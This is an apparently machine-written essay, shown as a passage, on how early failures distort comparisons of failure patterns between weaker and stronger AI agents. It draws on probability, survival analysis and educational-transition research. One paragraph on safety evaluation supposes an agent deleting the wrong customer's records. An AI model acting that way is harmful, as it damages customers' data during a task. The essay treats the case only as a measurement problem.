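# Selection effects in failure analysis: how early failures distort comparisons of weaker and stronger AI agents

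## How agents are tested in stages and how their failures are counted

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases people observe differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. It can affect the failure analysis of AI agents, in which researchers give an agent a number of tasks, sort its failed attempts by what went wrong, and compare the mix with another agent's. But many tasks have parts that come in a fixed order, and researchers learn nothing about the later parts from an attempt that fails in an early one. An agent that often fails early will therefore have few late failures on its record, however good or bad it is at the later parts.

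In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared a range of language models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer of computer parts. They reported that the weaker models failed mainly at using tools and planning, and the stronger ones mainly at common-sense reasoning. To judge how much of such a difference comes from the agents themselves, we need to know how the tests work and how people count the failures.

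### Agents, runs and stages

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, called the harness. A model alone only takes in and puts out text. It has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it can request a tool, such as a database search, but cannot run it. The harness calls the model, runs the requested tools, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control simulated robots and found that changing the harness could shift the same model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points, so one agent can perform worse than another without having a weaker model.

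A capability tier is a group of agents with similar overall success rates. Wang and colleagues use two tiers. The stronger tier has three agents that each solved between 24% and 34% of the tests in their main setting, and the weaker tier has five that each solved about 10% or fewer.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task (other writers call it a trial, rollout or trajectory). It produces a transcript, which records everything the model wrote, every tool call and every result. It also leaves the environment in a final state, which can differ from what the agent reported in the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, though success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

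A stage is a part of a task that the agent must complete before it can attempt the next part. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a robot completes three stages when it opens a fridge, puts a tomato inside and closes the fridge again. Office tasks have the same structure. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) divides a request to change tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option into four subtasks: retrieving the user's profile, listing the user's reservations, finding the cheapest alternative and modifying the booking. The agent needs the profile to list the reservations, and it needs both the right reservation and the cheapest flight to modify the booking. The order is only partial because, according to the paper, the agent can search for a cheap flight before it has the profile.

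Analysts have some choice in where one stage ends and the next begins. Song and colleagues split the modification again, into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and then making it, because the two can go wrong for different reasons and need different fixes. A coarser division would have counted both errors in the same category.

### From a failed run to a failure label

Each run is first graded. Where a program can check the result, it usually does, by running tests on the agent's code or looking up a reservation. Where answers can vary, a second language model may act as judge, as it did for Ritchie and colleagues, who used detailed rubrics written by people. Human graders are slower and cost more, and Anthropic recommends using them mostly to check the model judges. It also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that verifies the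 customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at once, and a pass-or-fail grade doesn't record that difference.

Verdicts can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after staff corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. Many of the early failures had little to do with the model's ability.

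A verdict doesn't show what went wrong or where, so somebody has to attach a failure label, which may name a failure mode (a wrong tool call, a repeated action), a stage, or both. Modes and stages should not be confused, because a wrong tool call can happen at any stage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labelled its runs with MAST, a list of fourteen failure modes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), and separately recorded where each error had entered. Each of the frequent modes corresponded to between 4 and 11 combinations of phase and affected part of the system. There is also no agreed list of modes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, collected more than sixty named categories, and grouped them into six clusters.

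Human labels are the most trusted, but they take a long time to produce. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical failed run and 62.5 hours on 170 of them. On a subset of 30 runs, their agreement averaged 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program can label runs if it has a correct solution to compare them with. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), for example, divides coding agents' runs into searching, reading and editing by aligning them with a known good fix.

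Increasingly, though, models read the records of failed runs. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a model writes a short analysis of each failed run and cites evidence for every claim. *ReCast* (2026) had three models vote on the step that caused each failure. They reached a majority on 1,112 of 1,496 runs, and the other 384 went to people. Agreement drops as the categories get finer. The two model judges in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.66 on the broad family of an error but only 0.30 on its exact category, so the paper draws no conclusions from single fine categories. A difference between two agents in a narrow failure mode may therefore be labelling noise, even if there is no selection effect. Worse, the judge sometimes blames an agent for a failure that no agent caused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found 25 runs in an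 existing collection that had ended when a content filter blocked a request and the experiment's own script printed a final answer. The collection's labels blamed an agent in all 25.

Labelling schemes also differ in how much of a run they record, and this matters more for comparisons than who does the labelling. First-failure labelling gives each failed run one label, for the earliest point at which it went wrong. Song and colleagues define a failure as the first unsuccessful subtask, because an early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong data, makes everything after it wrong. They ignore slips that the agent corrects without harm to the result. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend much the same approach to engineers as a starting point, and hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) adds that fixing the first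 failure often removes later ones.

Studies define the first failure in a run differently, so the same run could be assigned a different first failure in each. Barke and colleagues had their annotators mark every failure in a run and then pick the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. In one run, an earlier dataset had marked as decisive an error that the coordinating agent recovered from by giving the job to a different helper. The run failed only later, because of an invented file path. Wang and colleagues look for an irreversible event, such as the robot falling over, and take the earliest uncorrected mistake only if there is no such event. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) takes the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. Some runs, as *Locating Hidden Failures* points out, fail without any single decisive mistake, so an analysis of first mistakes has to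 leave them out.

In other studies, the annotator considers the whole run and names the one cause that best explains the result. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) assigns each failed run one primary stage and one primary capability, while noting that others may have contributed. If the evidence shows where the defect entered, that point determines the labels, so in practice the result can match a first-failure label. Song and colleagues object that a single label for a whole task is too imprecise. For example, "incorrect information retrieval" might mean that the agent misread a response, never fetched some item, or misunderstood what the user wanted.

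Other studies attach several labels to a run. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of agents for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), allows any number of causes but counts each at most once per run. The annotators in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assigned every label that applied, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* averaged 2.9 failure modes per run. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses a primary label for the earliest mistake and secondary labels for later problems that have their own evidence.

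Giving a failed run several labels preserves more of what happened, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because a late error can only be labelled if the run went on long enough to contain it. An error that follows another error is also poor evidence of how well the agent handles the later step, since, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, an early error changes the evidence and options available afterwards. If an agent opens the wrong file and then writes a useless repair, we learn little about the repair it would have written in the right file.

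### Failure shares, failure rates and truncation

Analysts compute two different quantities from the labels. The failure share of a mode is the fraction of an agent's failed runs that show that mode. *EmbodiedLab*, for instance, reports this share for each cause and each agent. The shares add up to 100% if each run has one label, but they can total much more if runs have several. The failure rate per stage reached is the number of failures at a stage divided by the number of runs that reached it, including those that later succeeded.

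Calculating the rate requires more detailed records, because someone has to decide which runs reached each stage. Wang and colleagues count a stage as reached if the run meets its condition or fails there. By this rule, a robot that drops the tomato before opening the fridge has reached a stage whose precondition it never met. Many tallies don't include the number of runs that reached each stage. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends a table with the last successful step in the rows and the first failure in the columns. Such a table shows clearly where runs fail, but because it includes only failures, a difficult step can look the same as one with many failures only because many runs reach it.

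Suppose two agents have to renew a parking permit on a city's website, which means logging in and then filling in a form. The first agent often cannot log in and the second nearly always can, but both are equally bad at the form. Most of the first agent's failures will be failed logins, and most of the second's will be botched forms. A reader who sees only these shares will rightly conclude that the first agent has trouble with logins, but will wrongly conclude that it is better at forms than the second. The first agent has a smaller share of form failures because it rarely reaches the form. If we count only the runs in which an agent reached the form, the two fail at the same rate.

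This is truncation by earlier failure: the later behaviour never took place, because the run failed before it could. Truncation differs from censoring, in which a later outcome exists but the record does not contain it. Medical statisticians draw nearly the same line. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, separate patients who missed a questionnaire, whose quality of life had some value that nobody wrote down, from patients who had died, for whom there was no value to write down. (The word follows this medical usage. In the older statistical sense, a truncated sample is one that omits all values beyond some limit, without even a count of them.)

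Agent records contain gaps of both kinds. If a run goes wrong at its second stage, continues, and goes wrong again at the fourth, first-failure labelling omits the later error, though anyone can still label it from the transcript. How an agent would have filled in a form it never opened is a hypothetical question that the transcript can't answer. For patients, Pham and colleagues doubt that such a question is even well defined, since it is unclear how the death would have been avoided. The question is more tractable for agents, because an evaluator can log in on the agent's behalf and see what it does next.

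Dividing by the runs that reached a stage can still give a misleading comparison. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* warns that when a treatment affects survival, and some patient trait affects both survival and the outcome, the survivors in the two arms are no longer comparable. Something similar can happen with permits. If the weaker agent gets past the login only on simple websites, and simple websites have simple forms, it is tested on easier forms and will look better at them than it is.

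Two tiers of agents can show different mixes of failures because they handle the same situation differently, or only because one gets into it more often. Ritchie and colleagues partly support the second explanation when they write that weaker models rarely met tasks on which common sense was the main obstacle, "because they failed earlier in the hierarchy". In one of their cases, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under returns. It retrieved all the relevant ones, including a message from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, but failed to see that this made the matter a return. An agent whose search misses that message cannot make the same mistake. However, their hierarchy ranks abilities, not the stages of a task, and a lapse of common sense can occur in the first step. Early failures can therefore explain the pattern only to the extent that tasks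 require common sense in later steps.

For a team that wants to improve a single agent, the bias does limited harm at first. The most frequent first failure stops the most runs, so it is sensible to start there. The bias does more harm when the team assumes the agent is good at the steps where few failures were counted. Once the login works, the runs that used to stop there reach the form, where many may fail, so the gain in finished permits may be small. Ritchie and colleagues want to use the pattern of failures both to set development priorities and to judge readiness for deployment, and the second use depends much more on what an agent did not get wrong.

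Safety evaluators rely even more on failure counts, since they often have to say which harmful behaviours an agent lacks. An agent that has never deleted the wrong customer's records may be careful, or it may never have reached the screen with the delete button. Both cases look the same in a list of failures. If a more capable successor reaches that screen and deletes the wrong records, it could seem to have acquired a new harmful behaviour, even if its predecessor would have done the same there.

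## What probability theory shows about failure shares

### From failure rates to failure shares

Take a task with a fixed sequence of stages, and let hₖ be an agent's failure rate among the runs that reach stage k. To fail first at stage k, a run has to pass all the earlier stages and then fail. The probability of this is

fₖ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ₋₁) × hₖ

The formula may seem to assume that success at one stage has no bearing on success at the next. It doesn't, because each rate already refers only to runs that passed the earlier stages. Adding up the fₖ over all the stages gives F, the probability that a run fails somewhere, and the failure share of stage k is

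sₖ = fₖ / F

Only hₖ measures how well the agent handles stage k. The share of failures at stage k also depends on the failure rates at earlier stages, which determine how many runs reach stage k, and on the rates at later stages, which add to F.

Suppose a weaker agent has failure rates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at three stages, and a stronger agent has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. They differ only at the first stage. If each makes 1,000 runs, we should expect these results:

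| | First fail at stage 1 | First fail at stage 2 | First fail at stage 3 | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, runs | 600 | 80 | 64 | 256 |
| Weaker agent, failure share | 81% | 11% | 9% | |
| Stronger agent, runs | 100 | 180 | 144 | 576 |
| Stronger agent, failure share | 24% | 42% | 34% | |

Both agents fail one time in five when they reach stage 2, and equally often when they reach stage 3. Yet the weaker agent seems to have trouble with the first stage and the stronger one with the other two. The stronger agent even has more than twice as many late failures, 324 against 144.

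Shares can also make an improvement look like a decline. If the stronger agent failed 10% of the time at each of the three stages, it would be half as likely as the weaker agent to fail at either late stage after reaching it. Those two stages would still account for 63% of its failures, compared with 19% of the weaker agent's.

A reader can sometimes undo the distortion if a study reports the overall success rate as well as the shares. Multiplying a share by F gives fₖ, and dividing fₖ by the fraction of runs that reached stage k gives hₖ. For the weaker agent's second stage, 10.75% of 0.744 is 0.08, and 0.08 divided by 0.4 is 0.2. This works only if all the runs have the same stages and each failed run has one label, for the stage where it first failed. It doesn't work for failure modes, which aren't tied to stages.

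Even without the success rate, we can compare the later stages with each other. The ratio of stage 3 failures to stage 2 failures is h₃(1 − h₂)/h₂, which does not depend on h₁. In the example, it is 4 to 5 for both agents. Two agents with different ratios must differ in at least one of the two late rates, but agents with the same ratio can also have different late rates. For example, an agent with late failure rates of 10% and about 9% would also have a ratio of 4 to 5.

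### Counting the runs that reach each stage

Something close to the invented example turns up in a robot benchmark. Shu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I2O2I-Nav*, had simulated robots leave one building, follow a route outdoors, enter a second building and find an object there. They compared two systems that use the same navigation policies. One runs the policies in a fixed chain. The other, the MODULAR-Agent, also checks whether each stage is complete and can replan a limited number of times. Each system attempted the same 174 missions, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

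| Stage | Fixed chain: failed / reached | Share of its failures | MODULAR-Agent: failed / reached | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 122 / 174 (70%) | 71% | 95 / 174 (55%) | 57% |
| Follow the outdoor route | 17 / 52 (33%) | 10% | 16 / 79 (20%) | 10% |
| Enter the second building | 25 / 35 (71%) | 15% | 30 / 63 (48%) | 18% |
| Find the object | 8 / 10 (80%) | 5% | 26 / 33 (79%) | 16% |

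Finding the object accounts for three times as large a share of the MODULAR-Agent's failures as of the fixed chain's, though the two systems fail at it at almost the same rate. The share for entering the second building also rises, from 15% to 18%, while the failure rate there drops by a third. On the outdoor route, the shares are equal even though the failure rates differ. Comparing the two systems by their shares would therefore be misleading for all three later stages. The similar failure rates at the last stage, finding the object, are weak evidence because only ten of the fixed chain's missions reached it. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

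Shu and colleagues also set out rules for counting. They write N₀ for the number of missions and Nₖ for the number that completed the first k stages in order. The success rate at stage k is then Nₖ / Nₖ₋₁, and Nₖ₋₁ − Nₖ missions first failed at that stage. If no mission reaches a stage, its rate is undefined rather than zero, since a robot that never entered the building has neither found nor missed the object. For the same reason, stages after the failure do not count as further failures. Shu and colleagues ask evaluators to publish all the Nₖ next to the rates and to state whether a proportion refers to all missions or only to failed ones. They also ask evaluators to label simulator crashes and server errors separately and to state whether they exclude or rerun those missions.

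Multiplying the stage success rates together gives the overall success rate, because the intermediate counts cancel. This holds however the stages depend on one another. But multiplying success rates from separate tests of each skill may not give the overall rate. Shu and colleagues ran such tests, with 200 episodes per skill. For the fixed chain, the product is 29% × 74% × 14.5% × 38%, or 1.2%, which is close to the 1.15% success rate of the full missions.

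Within the missions, the fixed chain entered the second building 29% of the time rather than 14.5%, and found the object 20% of the time rather than 38%. These two differences happen to cancel, so the agreement between the product and the observed rate doesn't show that the skills combine independently. For the MODULAR-Agent they don't cancel, and the product is 7.1% against an observed 4.0%. Shu and colleagues warn that even a gap like this doesn't establish that combining skills lowers performance, because starting positions, difficulty, history and budgets all differ between the two kinds of test. They add that stage rates within missions describe selected subsets of the missions.

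### When different tasks reach the same stage

As the permit example showed, dividing by the number of runs that reached a stage doesn't correct for differences in which runs got there. Suppose two agents each attempt 2,000 two-stage tasks, half easy and half hard. The weaker agent passes stage 1 on 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and the stronger agent on 95% and 90%. The agents are equally good at stage 2. Of the tasks that reach stage 2, both fail on 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

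| Failed at stage 2 / reached stage 2 | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 80 / 800 (10%) | 50 / 100 (50%) | 130 / 900 (14%) |
| Stronger agent | 95 / 950 (10%) | 450 / 900 (50%) | 545 / 1,850 (29%) |

Overall, the stronger agent seems to fail at stage 2 about twice as often as the weaker one, entirely because of the task mix. Hard tasks make up 11% of the weaker agent's runs that reach stage 2 and 49% of the stronger agent's. Splitting the runs by difficulty removes the gap. So does weighting both agents' results by the original mix of half easy and half hard tasks, which gives each a failure rate of 30%.

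The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how the difficulties of the two stages are related. Here, tasks with a hard first stage also have a hard second one. If the two difficulties were unrelated, tasks that passed stage 1 would be no easier at stage 2 than the rest, and the rate per stage reached would be fair. If the difficulties were inversely related, the weaker agent would look worse than it is. This could happen if cities with elaborate logins tended to have very short permit forms, because an agent that could manage only simple logins would then see mostly long forms.

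Splitting the runs also requires a good measure of difficulty. The weaker agent may well have passed stage 1 on the hundred easiest of the thousand hard tasks. If those tasks are also easier at stage 2, a comparison among "hard" tasks is still biased, although less than before.

### Difficulty that nobody recorded

Demographers have the same problem with mortality data, because the people most likely to die young are missing from the statistics on the old. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) calculated life tables for populations whose members differ in their underlying capacity for long life. They found that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate the mortality gap between pairs of populations. The unobserved difference is called frailty. For agents, frailty is the unrecorded difficulty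 of a task, which raises or lowers the chance of failure throughout the task. Researchers can try to estimate it from repeated runs, as Zhao (2026) does in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show that two groups are enough to produce most of the strange effects. In their first example, 80% of a population has a constant hazard (the rate of failure among those still at risk) of 0.06 per unit of time, and the other 20% has a constant hazard of 0.01. The hazard observed in the whole population starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units, although no individual's risk has changed, because most of the higher-hazard group has failed by then. Vaupel and Yashin point out that former prisoners' reoffending rate, which falls with time since release, could also decline without any change in individual risk. Similarly, if agents fail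 less often in the later steps of their runs, they may be becoming more reliable as they work, or most runs on hard tasks may already have failed.

Selection can also reverse a comparison between two populations. Vaupel and Yashin describe two populations, each with a robust group and a frail group. The robust groups have the same death rates, but the frail group dies faster in the disadvantaged population. That population therefore loses its frail members earlier, and after some age its observed death rate is lower than the other's, although neither of its groups has a lower death rate than its counterpart.

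To see how large the effect can be, we need a formula. In the model that Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, describe, a unit with frailty z has z times the baseline hazard μ(x) at time x. The observed hazard of the population is then

μ̄(x) = z̄(x) × μ(x)

where z̄(x) is the average frailty of the units that have survived to x. The average falls over time, and it falls faster in the population with the higher hazard.

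Suppose that, on any given task, the weaker agent is always twice as likely as the stronger one to fail in the next moment, and that the frailty of the tasks has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Demographers often choose the gamma distribution, partly because it keeps the algebra simple. At the start, the observed hazards differ by a factor of 2. By the time the stronger agent has failed half its tasks, the weaker agent has failed two thirds, and the observed hazards differ by a factor of 4/3, so someone comparing failure rates at that point would see only a third of the weaker agent's extra risk.

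In this model the factor never drops below 1 as long as the true ratio stays at 2 and the spread of frailty is the same for both agents, so selection alone can shrink the gap but cannot reverse it. The weaker agent can look better only if tasks vary more in difficulty for it than for the stronger agent, or if the true ratio declines, though not necessarily to 1. Vaupel and Missov's formula gives a reversal in this example if the true ratio drops below 1.5 from that moment on. At 1.4, the weaker agent would still be 40% more likely to fail on any given task, but its observed failure rate would be about 7% lower than the stronger agent's.

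Progress on early stages can therefore look like decline on later ones. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, medicine halves everyone's mortality before the age of 24 and changes nothing after it. With the rates they chose, the frail then make up 38% of those alive at 24 instead of 27%, so the observed death rate just after that age is about 11% higher. Likewise, a team that repairs its agent's login may see the failure rate at forms go up because the agent now reaches the forms on difficult websites too. The team may then look for a fault that the repair did not introduce.

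Giving both agents the same tasks does not prevent these selection effects, just as randomisation does not keep the survivors of a trial comparable. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a treatment that reduces the death rate of frail patients by a constant amount and does nothing for robust patients. As frail patients die, the treated and untreated groups both become increasingly robust, so the observed benefit shrinks towards zero. An experimenter who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that the treatment wears off.

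In *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) argue that if randomised groups have different hazard curves, the treatment must have had an effect, because the whole curves determine the chances of survival. They therefore think some statisticians go too far in concluding that hazards are useless for measuring treatment effects. But a difference at a single later moment can't be read as the treatment's effect at that moment. Their argument seems to carry over to agents that attempt the same tasks. If two agents have different sequences of stage rates, the agents differ (leaving chance aside), but a difference at stage 4 alone doesn't show that they differ in their ability at stage 4.

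Vaupel and Yashin suggest treating a convergence or crossover as a clue to selection. By that reasoning, an evaluator should suspect selection when an agent that is worse at every early stage looks better at the last one, though the weaker agent might really be better at that stage.

### Failure modes that can strike at any time

Many failure modes aren't tied to a particular stage, but one can still prevent another. If a wrong tool call ends a run, for example, the agent can't go on to draw a false conclusion in it. Medical statisticians have long studied this situation, which they call competing risks, because a patient who dies of a stroke can't later die of cancer.

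Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, distinguish two quantities. The cause-specific hazard of a type of event is the chance, per unit of time, that someone who has had no event yet will have one of that type. The cumulative incidence is the proportion of the whole group expected to have had that type of event by a given time. They suggest thinking of the data as arising in two steps. The sum of the hazards determines when an event happens, and their relative sizes at that moment determine its type. The cumulative incidence of one type therefore depends on all the hazards.

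Suppose tasks take 30 steps, and at each step the weaker agent has a 4% chance of a fatal wrong tool call and a 1% chance of a fatal false conclusion. The stronger agent has a 1% chance of each. False conclusions then end 16% of the weaker agent's runs and 23% of the stronger agent's, and make up 20% and 50% of their failures, even though both agents are equally prone to them at any given step. If we lower the stronger agent's chance of a false conclusion to 0.8% per step, false conclusions still end 19% of its runs, compared with 16% of the weaker agent's. Allignol and colleagues regard this as the hardest case to interpret, where a treatment lowers both hazards but one type of event becomes more common because the other hazard falls by more.

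Whether to use hazards or cumulative incidence depends on the question. According to *Competing risks and the clinical community*, cause-specific hazards suit questions about what causes a disease or whether a treatment works, and absolute risks suit prognosis and medical decisions. Hazards are likewise the right comparison for finding out whether a stronger agent is more prone to false conclusions. A company that wants to know how many of its customers' requests will end in a false conclusion needs the cumulative incidence, even though that figure partly depends on the agent's skill with tools.

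To estimate a cause-specific hazard, the analyst divides the number of failures of one type at each step by the number of runs still going. A run ended by another type of failure is removed from the count. Beyersmann and colleagues explain that this method doesn't require the risks to be independent, but they warn against reading the result as a description of a world in which only one of the risks exists.

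Developers often want to know how often an agent would draw false conclusions if they eliminated wrong tool calls. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that we cannot answer this kind of question from the usual records. He imagined that every individual has a potential survival time for each risk, which is the age at which it would die if that risk were the only one. We observe only the shortest of these times and the risk it belongs to. From this we can estimate the "crude" probabilities of surviving to some age and then dying from a particular cause while all the risks are present. But we want the "net" probabilities of surviving to some age if there were only one risk.

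Tsiatis showed that a model with independent risks can reproduce any set of crude probabilities exactly. To construct it, he treated the observed hazard of each risk as the hazard that would apply if that risk were alone, then multiplied the resulting survival curves together. The model fits perfectly even if the individuals who die of one cause would soon have died of the other, so even unlimited data of this kind cannot show whether the risks are independent. Tsiatis noted that researchers often assumed independence and expressed satisfaction when their model agreed with the data, but this agreement was no evidence for the assumption.

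The error can be large. In his illustration there are two risks, and the probability that the first potential survival time exceeds t₁ and the second exceeds t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂)

where δ determines how strongly the two are related. If the first risk were the only one, the probability of surviving to time t would be exp(−0.1t), which is 37% at t = 10. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate exp(−0.1t − δt²/2) instead. With δ = 0.02, one of the values Tsiatis used, that comes to 14%.

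In the three-stage example, 600 of the weaker agent's 1,000 runs fail at stage 1, and 80 of the other 400 fail at stage 2. If developers repaired stage 1 completely, those 600 runs would also reach stage 2. If they failed there at the same rate as the other 400, 20% of all runs would fail at stage 2. But the record is equally consistent with none of the 600 failing there, or all of them, so the true figure could be anywhere between 8% and 68%. Researchers in education and medicine have found ways to narrow such ranges.

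Tsiatis's result applies to records that contain only the time and type of each failure. For two standard families of survival models, *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which additional measured variables make the model identifiable. For agents, such variables might be the number of files in a repository or the length of a form. The conclusion then depends on the chosen model being right. Evaluators of agents can also remove one of the risks and run the task again, which Tsiatis's experimenters could not do.

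### Longer runs and small numbers

A longer run gives an agent more chances to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. After 69 steps, it is more likely than not to have made an error. Two agents with the same 1% chance of a fatal error per step can therefore fail at different rates. If one usually stops after 20 steps and the other continues for 60, a fatal error ends 18% of the first agent's runs and 45% of the second's.

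Drug trials have the same problem. Beyersmann and colleagues describe a trial of vandetanib, a drug for thyroid cancer, in which a larger proportion of the patients who received the drug had adverse events. But the drug also delayed the progression of the disease, so these patients were treated for longer and had more time to have an adverse event. Analyses based on hazards found no statistically significant increase. The raw proportions were therefore poor evidence that the drug was harmful, though the hazard analyses don't prove it harmless.

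The usual remedy is to divide the number of errors by the number of steps where one could have occurred. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested language models on tasks of up to 400 steps and calculated the error rate for one component of the task this way. In the runs on one machine, there were 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 errors in 385 steps after it, so the rate rose from about 0.1% to 1.3%. The count for each run stopped at its first error of any kind, because an earlier mistake still visible in the model's context might have caused a later one. Frailty would normally make an observed rate fall over time, so it does not obviously explain the increase. However, five errors are very few, and the researchers chose this way of counting after seeing the data. They call the result complementary evidence rather than a test.

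Steps are not always comparable between agents. If one agent edits a file in a single large step and another does it in ten small ones, the second will have a lower error rate per step even if they spoil the file equally often. Counting errors per stage reached may be a better way to compare agents whose steps differ in size.

Early failures leave fewer runs from which to estimate failure rates at later stages, so those estimates are less precise. Suppose an evaluator gives 80 tasks to each agent in the three-stage example. The weaker agent reaches stage 2 in about 32 runs and the stronger agent in about 72. If each agent fails stage 2 in 20% of those runs, the 95% margins of error are about 14 and 9 percentage points respectively, and the margin for the difference is about 17 points. The evaluator would have little chance of detecting a difference if the stronger agent actually failed half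 as often at stage 2, or somewhat more often.

Halving these margins takes four times as many tasks. Splitting the runs by difficulty corrects for the task mix but leaves even fewer runs in each group. If the 80 tasks had the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the example, 40 would be hard, and the weaker agent would reach stage 2 on only four of them.

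## How education and medicine handled the same problem

### Family background and the steps through school

A school career is structured like a staged task. Students must finish high school before they enter college, and we can't observe how a pupil who leaves at fourteen would have done later. Sociologists used to avoid this problem by modelling the highest grade people completed. According to *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions*, that work stressed how stable the influence of parents was. Mare (1977), in *Social Background and School Continuation Decisions*, instead split schooling into six transitions: finishing elementary school, entering high school, finishing high school, entering college, finishing college and starting postgraduate study.

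At each transition Mare kept only the men who had made the previous one. Studying college entry among all men would mix the effect of family background on that step with its effects on every earlier step. The model is a logistic regression:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = βⱼ₀ + βⱼ₁Xᵢ₁ + βⱼ₂Xᵢ₂ + …

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that man i makes transition j once he has reached it, and the X's describe his family. Each transition has its own coefficients. A coefficient of 0.10 means that one more unit of X raises the odds of continuing by about 10%. In agent terms, 1 − pᵢⱼ is a failure rate per stage reached, and the coefficients measure how that rate differs between groups.

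Mare worked with odds because differences in percentages can hide a strong association with family background when pass rates are high. Some researchers had argued that background could hardly matter in the early grades, since the law keeps nearly everyone in school. Mare replied that they had confused how high a pass rate is with how strongly it is associated with background. About 93% of the men finished elementary school, so differences in the percentage passing had to be small, but the few who failed could still come overwhelmingly from poor families.

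The main data came from a 1973 survey of American men, from which Mare used white men born between 1907 and 1951. These are the coefficients for three of the eight background measures at five of the six transitions:

| | Finish elementary school | Finish high school | Enter college | Finish college | Start postgraduate study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father's schooling, per year | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
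| Mother's schooling, per year | 0.168 | 0.082 | 0.094 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Family income, per $1,000 | 0.107 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.010 | −0.011 |
| Predictive error explained by all eight measures | 27% | 12% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

Father's occupation didn't fit the pattern. It had no significant effect before high school, and its largest effect was on finishing high school. But the general decline appeared in many countries, and Lucas (2001), in *Effectively Maintained Inequality*, called it nearly universal.

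It is tempting to conclude that families matter less as children grow up. Mare's own explanation was attrition. Background works partly through other traits, such as mental ability, and pupils with less ability leave earlier. The disadvantaged pupils who remain are therefore an increasingly select group, and the link between background and ability weakens among those still in school. Mare wrote the measured effect of father's schooling at transition t as approximately

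bₜ = βₜ₁ + γₜβₜ₂

where βₜ₁ is its direct effect, βₜ₂ is the effect of ability, and γₜ is the relation between father's schooling and ability among the pupils who have got that far. If γₜ falls, bₜ falls too, even if both effects stay the same.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Half the pupils from each background are able and half are less able. Disadvantaged pupils pass every transition with probability 75% if they are able and 25% if not. For advantaged pupils the figures are 90% and 50%. Advantage therefore triples the odds of passing at every transition, for able and less able pupils alike. A researcher who cannot see ability will find that advantage multiplies the odds by 2.3 at the first transition, 1.9 at the second and 1.8 at the third. The first figure is already below 3 because pooling able and less able pupils pulls the odds ratio toward 1. By the second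 transition, 75% of the remaining disadvantaged pupils are able, compared with 64% of the advantaged ones, which lowers the ratio further. The ratio rises back to 1.9 at the fourth transition because by then almost all the remaining disadvantaged pupils are able.

This is frailty again, with pupils in place of tasks and the two backgrounds in place of two agents.

Mare could test the explanation on about 1,900 military veterans, because the armed forces had recorded their scores on a qualifying test. The variance of the scores was 619 among all the men and 389 among college graduates, as one would expect if low scorers leave early. An extra year of father's schooling went with 1.05 more percentile points on the test in the whole sample and 0.45 among the graduates. Adding the score to the regressions had a striking effect on the first four transitions:

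| Coefficient of father's schooling | 8th grade | 9th grade | 12th grade | First year of college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test score | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| With the test score | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

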